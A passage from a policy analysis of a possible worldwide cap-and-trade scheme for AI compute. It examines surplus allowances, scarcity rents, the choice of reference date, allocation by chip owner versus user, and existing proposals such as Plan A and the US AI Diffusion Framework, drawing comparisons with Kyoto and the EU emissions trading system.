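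Spare allowances could still appear, most likely if the cap grows faster than the chip stock or if export controls stop one state from using its share.

### How growth changes the formula

Write $B$ for the compute a holder had on the baseline date, $m$ for the multiple of $B$ that the cap allows, and $G$ for the factor by which its compute would have grown without the cap. The surplus formula $S = A - E_0$ then becomes

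$$S = B(m - G)$$

For Russia in 2008–2012, $m$ was 1 and $G$ was about 0.67, so about a third of its allowances were surplus. For compute, $G$ is far above 1.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts the stock's average growth since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year. Quarterly sales grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 and have grown more slowly since 2024, at the 2.5-fold a year given earlier. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

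If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, about 13.3 million were added that year. Sales 2.5 times as large would add another 33 million in 2026 and bring the stock to 53 million, so $G$ for 2026 is roughly 2.7. A holder that had 100,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and grew at the same rate would be 170,000 short a year later under a cap frozen at its 2025 level.

Sales would have to fall very far before the stock of compute shrank, because chips bought in earlier years keep running. A country's emissions, by contrast, are counted afresh each year. Even if the industry had sold only half as much capacity in 2026 as in 2025, the stock would have grown by a third.

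Few chips are old enough to retire. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips, on the grounds that the last two years of shipments make up most of the stock. Its sales data support this, since the chips sold in 2022 were about 0.28 million H100e, or 1.4 per cent of the total at the end of 2025.

OpenAI's growth shows how quickly a baseline can become too low. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that the company used 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If a cap had given OpenAI allowances equal to its compute at the end of 2023, they would have covered 6 per cent of its compute two years later.

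### Two kinds of windfall

Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 H100e when a cap begins and receives 100,000 free allowances, which trade at $10,000 each. Without the cap it would have had 270,000 H100e a year later, so it has no surplus. But it gains $1 billion in scarcity rent, because it would have had to buy those allowances if they had been auctioned.

As with Kyoto's allowances, selling an allowance effectively loosens the cap only if the allowance is surplus, because otherwise the cloud company would have to switch off one H100e for every allowance it sold.

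A surplus also reduces scarcity rent. When the whole market has more allowances than it needs, the price falls towards zero and free allowances are worth little, as happened in the trial phase of the EU's emissions trading system. Fast growth in demand raises the price, so under a tight compute cap the larger windfall would probably come from scarcity rent rather than surplus allowances.

### What European power companies earned

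The EU's emissions trading system gave power companies a large scarcity rent before the permit price collapsed. The system began in 2005 and issued permits for more than 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, nearly all of them free. The power sector received about 60 per cent of the permits, and electricity prices rose even though most permits were free.

Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen explain why in *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector* (2006). A company that uses a permit to run a power station can't sell that permit, so using it costs the company the market price even if the permit was free. At €20 a tonne, this adds €17 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from a typical coal plant and €9.60 to one from an efficient gas plant. In a competitive market, the price of electricity rises by the extra cost of the most expensive plant still needed to meet demand.

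They compared 2005 prices of electricity for delivery in 2006 with fuel and permit costs to measure how much of the permit cost reached customers. In the Netherlands, companies passed on about 80 per cent of the permit cost. In Germany, the estimates were 60 per cent for off-peak hours and 117 per cent for peak hours.

The German peak figure is probably too high because gas became more expensive in the same year. The estimates also depend on the period, since the Dutch peak rate is only 38 per cent for January to July. A separate hour-by-hour comparison of German prices with those of 2004 suggested that companies there had passed on the full cost.

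Sijm and colleagues then used a model of the electricity market in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands to estimate the effect on profits at a permit price of €20. The model separates what companies would gain or lose if they had to buy every permit from what they gain from getting most permits free.

| Scenario | Change in profits if companies buy all permits (€ billion) | Extra profit from free permits (€ billion) | Total (€ billion) | Total, compared with profits before trading |
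|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full competition, fixed demand | 5.9 | 7.7 | 13.6 | +98% |
| Full competition, demand falls strongly as prices rise | 1.7 | 6.3 | 8.0 | +57% |
| Large companies use market power, demand falls a little | −0.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 | +11% |
| Large companies use market power, demand falls strongly | −0.5 | 5.3 | 4.8 | +15% |

The model assumes that free permits cover 90 per cent of the companies' emissions. The companies have to buy the rest, so they have no surplus, and the €5.3–7.7 billion from free permits is all scarcity rent. Sijm and colleagues say these figures show only the order of magnitude, because the model leaves out new investment and the threat of government intervention.

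The effect also varied by company. Those with many nuclear plants, such as EdF and E.ON, gained from higher electricity prices even if they had to buy all their permits. STEAG, which burnt only coal, would have lost money if it had to buy its permits but made a profit when they were free. Governments gave out free permits partly to win the support of large emitters, and the model suggests that they gave far more than needed to protect the industry's overall profits.

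Cloud companies would be in a similar position under a compute cap. If the cap fixes the number of chips, the price of renting one rises until demand matches supply, whether or not the owners paid for their allowances. According to Epoch AI, rental prices have risen by about 30 per cent in 2026 without a cap, because demand grew faster than supply.

AI developers that rent their chips would pay for this. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If a cap raised its rents by 30 per cent, the same capacity would cost it $15 billion more a year. Its costs would rise gradually, since OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*). Like the nuclear plants, owners of clusters too small for the cap could charge the higher rent without needing any allowances.

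### A cap that grows faster than the chip stock

Governments might let a cap rise every year so that AI could keep developing. They would then have to forecast growth, and a forecast that was too high would give everyone surplus allowances at once.

Suppose a cap began at 20 million allowances at the end of 2025 and rose 3.3-fold a year, the average growth rate since 2022. There would be 66 million allowances at the end of 2026. On the current sales trend, the stock of compute would then be 53 million H100e, so a fifth of the allowances would be surplus. By the end of 2027, there would be 218 million allowances for 137 million H100e, and 37 per cent would be surplus.

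The gap would be wider if sales slowed further, which is plausible. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year and takes most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction. Epoch AI argues that compute can't keep growing at its recent pace for long unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

This is the most realistic route to a worldwide surplus, and it resembles the mistake at Kyoto, where negotiators left room for a recovery that came too late. But it depends on governments choosing a generous cap. If they adopted a cap to slow AI down, they would set it to grow more slowly than the trend in compute, and everyone would be short of allowances.

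A smaller, temporary surplus could come from the delay between buying chips and running them. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, only about 12 to 16 million were in operation. If governments based allowances on chips delivered but required them only for chips in use, a company with 100,000 H100e delivered and 70,000 running would have 30,000 spare allowances. It could lease them out for a few months, but it could sell them permanently only if it planned never to run the remaining chips.

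### A cap that counts chips

A cap on the number of chips can produce a surplus for holders of old hardware. Suppose a company has 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each worth about 0.32 H100 equivalents (H100e), and receives a permit for each chip. A year later, it needs 2.7 times as much computing capacity, or about 85,000 H100e. If it replaces its A100s with Google's TPUv7 chips, at 2.3 H100e each, it needs only 37,000 chips and has 63,000 spare permits.

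The surplus is gone a year later, when another 2.7-fold increase brings the company's need to about 230,000 H100e, which takes 100,000 of the new chips. In general, a cap on the number of chips creates a surplus only when replacing old chips multiplies the capacity per chip by more than $G$.

A compute cap is unlikely to create surplus allowances for holders whose chips are already up to date. In the Broadcom shipments described earlier, capacity per chip rose by about a fifth in three months. Even if that unusual jump were repeated every quarter, capacity per chip would grow 2.1-fold a year, less than the 2.7-fold growth in need.

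Counting H100e would prevent most surpluses of this kind, but chips also improve in ways that the unit doesn't measure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Each H100e could therefore do about 77 per cent more of this work on average. If a company with 100,000 H100e moved to hardware with that improvement and needed 50 per cent more agentic inference, it would need only about 85,000 H100e and would have about 15,000 allowances left.

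The improvement in hardware is well documented, but a surplus from it is speculative while companies want far more than 50 per cent extra.

### A state that can't buy new chips

Export controls could produce a surplus more like Russia's, because they hold down one state's compute for reasons unrelated to the cap. The chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market made up around 15 per cent of its AI chip sales until US controls blocked them, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

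China would still not have a surplus under a frozen cap. It had about 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If Nvidia accounts for about 60 per cent of the 33 million H100e sold worldwide, Huawei would produce at most about 0.8 million, so Huawei's chips alone could increase China's stock by up to 45 per cent.

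If the cap instead let every holder double its compute in 2026, China would have 3.6 million allowances for about 2.6 million H100e. The surplus of 1 million would be worth $10 billion at $10,000 each. American companies would be the obvious buyers, since their compute would have grown 2.7-fold without the cap. They would be paying China for a surplus that US export controls had created.

This estimate leaves out imports, further smuggling and other Chinese chip makers, all of which would shrink the surplus. US policy also changes, and Epoch AI expected Nvidia to sell its H200 in China in 2026. But the gap could widen if the controls stay in place. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory chips.

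A state with no chip industry would be worse off and could have a surplus even under a frozen cap. Suppose it has 100,000 H100e when sanctions cut off all imports, and a fifth of its remaining chips wear out each year. After three years it has about 51,000 H100e and 49,000 surplus allowances. Chips probably last three to six years, so the assumed rate is plausible, although the state would try to keep old chips running longer.

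Lost access has more support in recent events than any other condition for a surplus. The size of the surplus would depend on how complete the controls were and whether the cap left room for growth.

### Falling demand and closed companies

If demand for AI services fell, whether that created surplus allowances would depend on whether the cap limited yearly chip production or the total stock of chips. Suppose governments capped yearly production at the 2026 level of 33 million H100e, and buyers then ordered a quarter less in 2027. Producers would use 25 million allowances and have 8 million to sell or save. If governments instead froze the total stock at 53 million H100e, the same fall in orders would leave no surplus, because buyers would still want 25 million H100e on top of what they already had.

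A recession is much more likely to create surplus allowances under a cap on chip production than under a cap on the stock of chips. Yearly production can drop quickly, as Soviet emissions did, while the stock falls only when holders retire more chips than they buy.

Demand showed little sign of falling in 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate from May that demand for tokens, the units of text that AI models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Demand could collapse, especially if companies stop earning enough to justify their spending, but for now that is speculative.

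Chips wearing out wouldn't by itself create a surplus while demand is strong, because companies need their allowances for the replacements. But if a company closes, its permanent allowances remain. Suppose it had 50,000 H100e and its creditors take over 50,000 allowances. If its customers move their work to other providers, those providers need more chips and can buy the allowances, so the market as a whole has no surplus. If the work disappears, all 50,000 allowances are surplus, like those for Soviet factories that closed and never reopened.

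### Tenants who leave

Allowances given to the countries that host chips could become surplus when foreign tenants leave. Suppose a country's data centres held 500,000 H100e on the baseline date, and a foreign company used 200,000 of them. When its contract ends, the company moves its work to new chips in a neighbouring country. If nobody rents the empty capacity and the owner scraps or exports the chips, the first country has 200,000 surplus allowances.

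Whether selling the 200,000 surplus allowances raises total compute depends on where the tenant went. If the neighbour is also under the cap, it needs 200,000 extra allowances to host the tenant, so the sale doesn't raise the total. If the neighbour is outside the cap, the tenant needs no allowances there. A buyer in a capped country can then use the 200,000 to run more chips, which raises the world total by 200,000 H100e.

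Large users can switch providers. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal moved compute from one developer to another without moving any chips, so the host country's total compute would not have changed.

A lasting surplus of this kind is speculative for now. Long-term contracts slow departures, and while chips are scarce, an owner should easily find another tenant. The risk would grow if the cap covered only some countries, because a tenant could then avoid the cost of allowances by moving to a country outside the cap.

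## Who would gain from an earlier or a later reference date?

A later reference date would give more allowances to the largest American technology companies, and an earlier one would probably give more to China. For AI developers that rent their chips, the date matters less than whether allowances go to a chip's owner or its user. States with almost no chips would get almost nothing in any of these cases.

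Suppose governments cap the world's AI compute at 20 million H100e, which is roughly the capacity of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Each holder receives

$$A_i = 20\text{ million} \times \frac{h_i}{H}$$

allowances, where $h_i$ is its compute on the reference date and $H$ is the world total on that date.

Suppose also that each allowance is permanent and worth $10,000. This price is only an illustration, because nobody has ever traded such an allowance, and the dollar figures below rise and fall in proportion to it. For comparison, one H100e of capacity earns about $8,300 a year if, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's recent B200 and B300 chips rent for $3 an hour and are in use 80 per cent of the time.

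### The largest owners

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more AI compute than any other companies. Epoch AI estimates that they held 63 per cent of the world total in the first quarter of 2024 and 71 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2025. They would receive 12.6 million allowances with a March 2024 reference date and 14.2 million with an end-2025 date. The extra 1.6 million allowances would be worth $16 billion.

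A holder gains from a later date only if its compute grows faster than the world's. Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures add up to about 2.5 million H100e by the end of March 2024, so the world's stock grew eightfold from then to the end of 2025. The five companies' stock grew ninefold, from 1.6 million to 14.2 million H100e.

The five companies' share rose because of chips they designed themselves. Google's TPUs went from 13 per cent of the world's compute to nearly 20 per cent, and Amazon's own chips from about 5 to 9 per cent. Without those chips, the five companies' share would have fallen from roughly 45 to 42 per cent. A later date therefore favours companies that could add their own chips to those they bought from Nvidia, though Epoch AI describes some of its Amazon figures as speculative.

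How much the five companies would gain from the later date is less certain than whether they would gain, because Epoch AI has no data on Amazon's chips before 2024. If Amazon added its older chips at the same rate throughout 2023 as in early 2024, the five companies already held about 66 per cent of the total in March 2024, and the later date would give them only about 1 million extra allowances.

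The gain would disappear if, in March 2024, the five companies held 200,000 more H100e than Epoch AI estimates and other buyers held 200,000 fewer. That is about one in seven of the H100-class chips Nvidia had sold by then. An error of that size is possible because Epoch AI extends analysts' estimates for 2024 back to 2023 to work out who bought what. An error in Nvidia's total sales would matter less, since it would change the companies' compute and the world's together.

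### China

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies held about 244,000 H100e at the beginning of 2024 and 1.16 million at the end of 2025. The New York Times published the estimates, and Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, a chip industry newsletter, quoted them. "The beginning of 2024" probably means the end of March, because Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market, Huawei's chips and about 15 per cent of early A100 sales add up to 248,000 H100e by then, but only about 180,000 three months earlier.

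China's share was about 10 per cent in March 2024 and fell to between 5 and 6 per cent by the end of 2025. Moving the reference date from March 2024 to the end of 2025 would reduce China's allowances from about 1.95 million to 1.16 million, a difference worth $8 billion. All the other holders outside the five American companies would also lose about 0.8 million allowances between them.

With the March 2024 date, China would start with 0.8 million more allowances than legally acquired chips. This is the closest parallel to Russia's position under Kyoto, where an old baseline also favoured a holder whose share had since fallen. The five American companies would start 1.6 million allowances short and would have to buy allowances or switch off chips.

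The spare allowances would probably last about a year. Huawei expects to ship around 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Chip Briefing quotes. If those chips have the same average rating as its 2025 chips, they would total about 1 million H100e, somewhat more than Epoch AI's forecast implies.

Counting smuggled chips could reverse China's preference for an early date. It would raise China's end-2025 allocation to 1.8 million under Epoch AI's central estimate, almost as much as China would get from an early date that ignored smuggling, and to 2.8 million at the top of the estimate's range. The world total would stay the same, because Epoch AI already counts these chips as sales to someone else. Chinese negotiators might therefore accept a later date in exchange for an amnesty on smuggled chips.

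Even the count of legal chips depends on which products it includes. Epoch AI includes only Huawei among Chinese chip makers. The market research firm IDC counted 1.65 million AI chips from Chinese makers in 2025, about 812,000 of them from Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. If the other 838,000 were each as fast as Huawei's older 910B chip, they would add about 0.28 million H100e, or a quarter of China's total. IDC also counted 2.2 million Nvidia cards, four times the number of H20s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold that year, so the two counts evidently cover different products.

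The choice of unit matters even more. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, argues that the H20 may be better than the H100 at running finished models, although it counts as only 0.15 H100e. Chinese buyers acquired nearly 1.5 million H20s. If each counted as a full H100, China's compute at the end of 2025 would more than double, to 2.4 million H100e.

Estimates of China's national share therefore vary widely. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates of roughly 15 per cent for China and 70 per cent for the United States. The research firm Bernstein put China's compute in 2025 at about 14 per cent of America's, which would be roughly a tenth of the world total. Each percentage point equals 200,000 allowances, so the gap between 5 and 15 per cent amounts to 2 million, more than any change of date would add or remove. These estimates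 use different methods, so comparing them can't show whether China's share rose or fell. The fall from 10 to under 6 per cent is more reliable because both figures come from the same kind of count.

### A date after 2025

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's published compute shares for the five American companies still ended at the fourth quarter of 2025. Later shares could be quite different, because when compute is growing fast, a baseline mostly reflects the previous year's purchases. Two-thirds of the compute in existence at the end of 2025 was less than a year old, whereas Russia's 1990 baseline reflected industry built over decades.

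If chip makers sell 33 million H100e in 2026, as the current trend suggests, those sales will make up 62 per cent of the stock at the end of the year. If the five companies buy 60 per cent of that compute, their share of the stock will fall to 64 per cent, close to its level in March 2024. If they buy 80 per cent, their share will rise to 77 per cent. The two cases differ by 2.5 million allowances.

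The evidence for 2026 is mixed. Nvidia said that other customers led the growth in its data-centre sales in the quarter that ended in January 2026. But Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter. Some of these TPUs may not belong to Google, because Broadcom planned to start selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic. If Anthropic buys its own chips, a late enough reference date would give it allowances even if chips were counted by owner.

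### Owners and tenants

With the reference date kept at the end of 2025, the table shows how many of the 20 million allowances each holder would receive if compute were counted by owner or by user. It divides each holder's compute by the 20 million H100e sold by that date. The ranges in brackets are Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals.

| Million allowances | By owner, March 2024 | By owner, end of 2025 | By user, end of 2025 |
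|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest US owners | 12.6 | 14.2 | no estimate |
| Google alone | no estimate | 5.0 | about 2.5 or more |
| Meta alone | no estimate | 2.3 | about 2.3 or more |
| Chinese companies, legal chips only | 1.95 | 1.16 | no estimate |
| Chinese companies, with smuggled chips | no estimate | 1.8 (1.5–2.8) | no estimate |
| OpenAI | almost none | almost none | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Anthropic | almost none | almost none | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
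| SpaceX, owner of xAI | almost none | 0.55 | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |
| CoreWeave | no estimate | 0.85 (0.81–0.87) | almost none |

OpenAI would get almost nothing if compute were counted by owner, but about $17 billion in allowances if it were counted by user. That is slightly more than the five largest owners together would gain from moving the date by 21 months. Anthropic would gain about $12 billion from a count by user. These conclusions hold despite the uncertainty in the estimates, since even the low ends of the two ranges add up to 2.1 million allowances.

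If compute were counted by owner, the allowances for both developers' compute would go to their cloud providers, such as CoreWeave. Amazon would get about 500,000 allowances just for Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic.

Google would get a smaller allocation if compute were counted by user. The company says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies but also runs Google's own models for business customers. Google would therefore keep the other half of its allocation and some of the cloud half. Meta has no cloud business and rents extra chips from others, so it would keep its whole allocation and probably gain a little.

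Counting chips by user instead of by owner would have made little difference to SpaceX at the end of 2025, because xAI mostly used chips that the company owned. But if the reference date fell after SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic in 2026, counting by user would move about 300,000 H100e from SpaceX's baseline to Anthropic's.

Who holds the allowances also affects bargaining between tenants and landlords. If OpenAI held allowances for 1.74 million H100e, cloud companies with idle chips would compete to host it, and it could leave a landlord that charged too much. If Microsoft held them, OpenAI could move only to a provider that had allowances to spare. Long-term contracts would delay this effect.

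A count by user also needs a rule for models that one company develops and another hosts. Microsoft's cloud runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Epoch AI leaves this use out of OpenAI's compute but estimates that it could add around 25 per cent, with 50 per cent as an upper bound. Counting the extra 25 per cent as OpenAI's use would give the company about 440,000 more allowances. Anthropic's models also run on other companies' clouds, and Epoch AI estimates that this would add about the same percentage.

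Users would receive more than the table shows if governments counted only running chips. OpenAI used 11 to 15 per cent of the 12 to 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, so it would receive 2.2 to 2.9 million of the 20 million allowances.

Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, used 1.58 million H100e of compute at the end of 2025, but the range of 1.0 to 2.5 million includes OpenAI's entire range, so it is unclear which of the two used more. Epoch AI is more confident that Anthropic used much less than OpenAI.

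The date still matters to tenants, though less than the rule does. OpenAI used 6.6 per cent of the compute sold by the end of 2023, 5.6 per cent a year later and 8.7 per cent at the end of 2025. Those shares would give it 1.3, 1.1 and 1.7 million allowances respectively. The 2023 share is probably too high, because the world total for that year leaves out chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

### States with few chips

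American companies control about 80 per cent of the computing power behind AI, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in the New York Times, citing Epoch AI. China has 5 to 6 per cent, which leaves about 14 per cent, or 2.8 million allowances, for everyone else. Some of those allowances are for chips that smugglers took to China.

American companies would receive about 46 allowances for every thousand Americans. Companies outside the United States and China would receive about 0.4 for every thousand people who live there, roughly a hundredth as many, and most of those would go to a few rich countries.

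Counting by host country wouldn't change this much. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, a web page that maps computing clusters from an Epoch AI dataset, puts 77.6 per cent of capacity in the United States and 10.8 per cent in China. All other states host the remaining 11.6 per cent, which would give them 2.3 million allowances between them. This is weak evidence, because the map covers just the 482 of the dataset's 786 clusters with known locations and performance, but only a very large error would change the overall picture.

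Counting compute by user might help some poorer states, because their companies can rent chips from foreign clouds. The gain can't be large unless those companies already rent a lot of compute.

Kyoto limited only industrialised countries' emissions, so a developing country that had emitted little in 1990 could build power stations without buying allowances. But a worldwide compute cap would leave a state that had no chips on the reference date with no right to run any, apart from small clusters below the cap's threshold. Moving the date would not help a state that also had no chips on the new date.

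Such a state could refuse to join, but the cap might still limit it, because the governments that host the few makers of advanced AI chips could block sales to non-members. Kyoto's members had no comparable way to stop an outsider from burning its own coal.

### Late builders

Holders that started building between March 2024 and the end of 2025 would lose the most from an early date. xAI switched on its first Colossus chips in the summer of 2024, so SpaceX would get almost no allowances with a March 2024 date, compared with 550,000 with a date at the end of 2025. The later date would be worth $5.5 billion more to SpaceX, about a third of the combined gain for the five largest owners.

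Oracle is a late builder among those five. Its capital spending rose from about $11 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought about 5 per cent of Nvidia's AI chips in 2024 and 7 to 8 per cent in 2025, while Microsoft's share stayed at about 21 per cent. The five companies can therefore have different interests in the choice of reference date even when their combined total is rising.

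Several governments also started late. Nvidia made 15 per cent of its 2025 data-centre revenue from what it calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments promote to build up their countries' AI capacity. It named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain as the main customers. If sovereign AI buyers received the same share of the chips, they acquired roughly 1.3 million H100e that year.

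A reference date at the end of 2025 would give those projects about 1.3 million allowances, worth $13 billion, while a March 2024 date would count none of those chips. The estimate is rough because "sovereign AI" is a marketing term and companies own most of the chips. Middle-sized countries with new data centres would still have a clear reason to side with the large American companies in favouring a later date.

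A state that starts building AI compute after the reference date has to buy allowances. If it built a data centre with 100,000 H100e in 2027, the chips would cost about $1.7 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $43,000 for a B300, and allowances at $10,000 per H100e would add $1 billion. A company that already ran the same chips on the reference date would have received those allowances free.

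## Which allocation rules would reduce unearned gains?

If governments sold compute allowances or divided them equally, nobody would gain just from having held chips on the right date. But those gains might also persuade the largest holders to accept a cap. Two existing proposals would sell permits, a third would give them away according to efficiency, and a 2025 US regulation set the same limit for most countries.

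### Proposals to sell permits

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026). The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. According to a forum summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the group puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

In the scenario, countries limit how many robots and how much compute they build each year. Governments sell building permits "to the highest bidder", companies can trade them, and citizens share the revenue as a dividend. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) treats this as equivalent to a tax on compute and robots that pays for a basic income. A few owners would still hold most of the chips, but everyone would receive some of the income from them. Companies would also find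 the charge harder to dodge than an ordinary tax, because they would have to pay it before building anything.

In the scenario, the United States has a cap of 80 million robots in 2032, and a robot permit costs around $200,000. Selling all the permits would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 per American, which is close to the scenario's dividend of $45,000 that year. These are assumptions about an economy that AI has already transformed, so they can't be used to estimate prices today.

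Plan A's auction would leave one windfall in place, because companies would need permits to build new chips but not to keep the ones they had. If the cap made compute scarce, owners of existing chips could charge higher rents without paying for a permit. The gain would shrink as new chips outnumbered the old ones.

The auction also needs a limit below what companies would otherwise produce. The scenario lets production grow fourfold a year. Chip makers added about 13.3 million H100e in 2025, so the same rule would have allowed 53 million in 2026, more than the 33 million that the sales trend implies. The forum summary instead gives a limit of one doubling a year, which would have allowed about 27 million and forced companies to compete for permits. Under the looser limit, the auction would raise almost no money, but no company would end up with surplus permits, because companies don't buy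 permits they don't need.

Auctions settle which companies get permits, but countries first have to agree on their national caps. One reviewer of Plan A expected that, for robots, this would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, and saw no obvious compromise. A per-person limit would shrink China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to caps based on how many robots each country already had.

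For compute, the two countries' interests are reversed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American compute at about ten times China's. The United States would get about 91 per cent of a joint cap divided by existing compute, but about 20 per cent of one divided by population. A deal that used existing stocks to allocate both robots and compute would favour China on robots and the United States on compute, which might make it easier to accept than either cap alone. That is speculative, since the two governments may not think robots and chips equally important.

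In a February 2026 World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a narrower scheme. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs in a given period, and developers would need permits for the compute they used. Independent evaluators would judge each developer's safeguards, and the regulator would use the result to set a multiplier on the number of permits required. A run of 100 units would need 80 permits with a multiplier of 0.8 and 150 with a multiplier of 1.5. Auction revenue would help pay for audits and evaluations in countries that can't yet carry them out.

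No developer would gain from its past under this scheme, but the multiplier could become a new source of unearned gains. If the average multiplier were 0.8, 100 permits would cover 125 units of compute, so lenient evaluations would loosen the cap. Developers would have a reason to lobby for lower multipliers, as American power companies lobbied Congress over sulphur permits.

### Free permits for efficient companies

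Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi, who wrote *AI Cap-and-Trade*, reject both auctions and equal shares. They expect that companies would move abroad if they had to pay for allowances, which they call "AI leakage". They also think it would be unfair to give OpenAI, with its hundreds of millions of users, no more allowances than a start-up such as Harvey AI. They would instead give each company free allowances for inference, the running of finished models, and leave training uncapped:

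$$A_i = O_i \times B \times C_i$$

$O_i$ is the amount of computation company $i$ performs, and $B$ is a benchmark for the power each unit of computation should need. $C_i$ is an "assistance factor" that the regulator can raise or lower, for example to reward clean energy.

Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computation, the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of computation, and the assistance factor is 1. Both receive 100 allowances. If the first company needs only 0.8 units of power per unit of computation, it uses 80 allowances and can sell 20. If the second needs 1.25, it has to buy 25.

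The formula doesn't use a past year, so the baseline can't go out of date as Russia's did. But if the first company was already efficient before the scheme began, its 20 spare allowances are a surplus, because it did nothing to earn them. New chips also use less power per operation than old ones, so most companies would eventually beat the benchmark unless the regulator kept lowering it.

A more serious problem is that a company receives more allowances when it computes more. Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would compute less under their scheme, but the proof treats each company's limit as fixed, while the allocation formula raises the limit with use. If the efficient company computes one more unit, it receives one more allowance, uses 0.8 of it and sells the other 0.2. It would therefore compute more than it would without the scheme.

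Measuring output with a two-year rolling average, as the EU does, would delay this reward but not remove it. The scheme could make each unit of computation more efficient, but it wouldn't limit total computation unless the regulator cut the assistance factors whenever use grew.

Their argument about leakage also has a gap. A company that receives free allowances based on its past activity can move abroad and sell them, so the allowances give it no reason to stay. Free allowances prevent leakage only if a company loses them when it leaves or cuts back. Bornstein and Bedi's formula does this, but the same feature rewards extra computation.

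### The same limit for most countries

The US government's AI Diffusion Framework came closer than any of these proposals to dividing up compute by rule. The Biden administration published it in January 2025, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May, just before companies had to comply. By July, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had described the framework's caps as rescinded.

The framework limited exports of American chips and did not set a worldwide cap. It divided countries into three groups, as explained in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Close allies faced almost no restrictions, and countries under an arms embargo, such as China and Russia, remained barred. Each country in the large middle group could import a limited amount between 2025 and 2027:

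$$\sum_c n_c \times \text{TPP}_c \le 790{,}000{,}000$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of chips of type $c$, and TPP (total processing performance) is the measure the MIRI treaty draft uses. The limit equaled about 50,000 H100s.

Weaker chips such as the H20 did not count towards the limit, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). A country could therefore have imported a million H20s (150,000 H100e) without using any of its allocation.

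A country could double its limit by signing an agreement with the United States. Any company in the middle group could also buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Cloud providers that met strict security rules could exceed the country limits, but they could keep no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country, or 25 per cent across the whole group.

These rules avoided both of Kyoto's problems. The limits didn't depend on past purchases, so an old baseline couldn't favour anyone, and a country that imported less than its limit couldn't sell the difference.

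But an equal limit for every country allows far more chips per person in small countries than in large ones. Switzerland and India were both in the middle group, so Switzerland could import about 160 times as many chips per person as India. The Carnegie Endowment expected India to reach its limit quickly, although most countries would have had enough for much of their commercial use. India and Israel complained that the United States had left them out of the favoured group.

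Rhodium Group also objected that the framework split the EU's internal market by favouring only some member states, and warned that fixed limits could become obsolete. An allocation of 50,000 H100e was about 0.7 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024, but only 0.25 per cent a year later.

### Correcting a baseline

Governments could also keep grandfathering and try to remove the worst of its windfalls. *Regulatory Trading* (Weisbach, 2023) found only isolated uses of tradable permits outside environmental and resource policy, such as taxi licences and airport landing slots, so governments have few examples to copy from other fields.

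**A past date.** Basing allowances on a date that has already passed prevents a rush to buy chips to get more of them. But governments with new national projects and late builders such as SpaceX would object to an old date, which could also give China a windfall like Russia's under Kyoto. The best date is therefore a recent one that falls before governments start discussing a cap in public.

Plan A could supply such a date. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries would publicly declare their compute, then pause training runs and negotiate for a long time. A company couldn't raise its declared total by buying chips during the talks. But if chip sales continued at their present pace, the declared figures would be badly out of date within a year. A government that expected its declaration to become its baseline would also have a reason to exaggerate.

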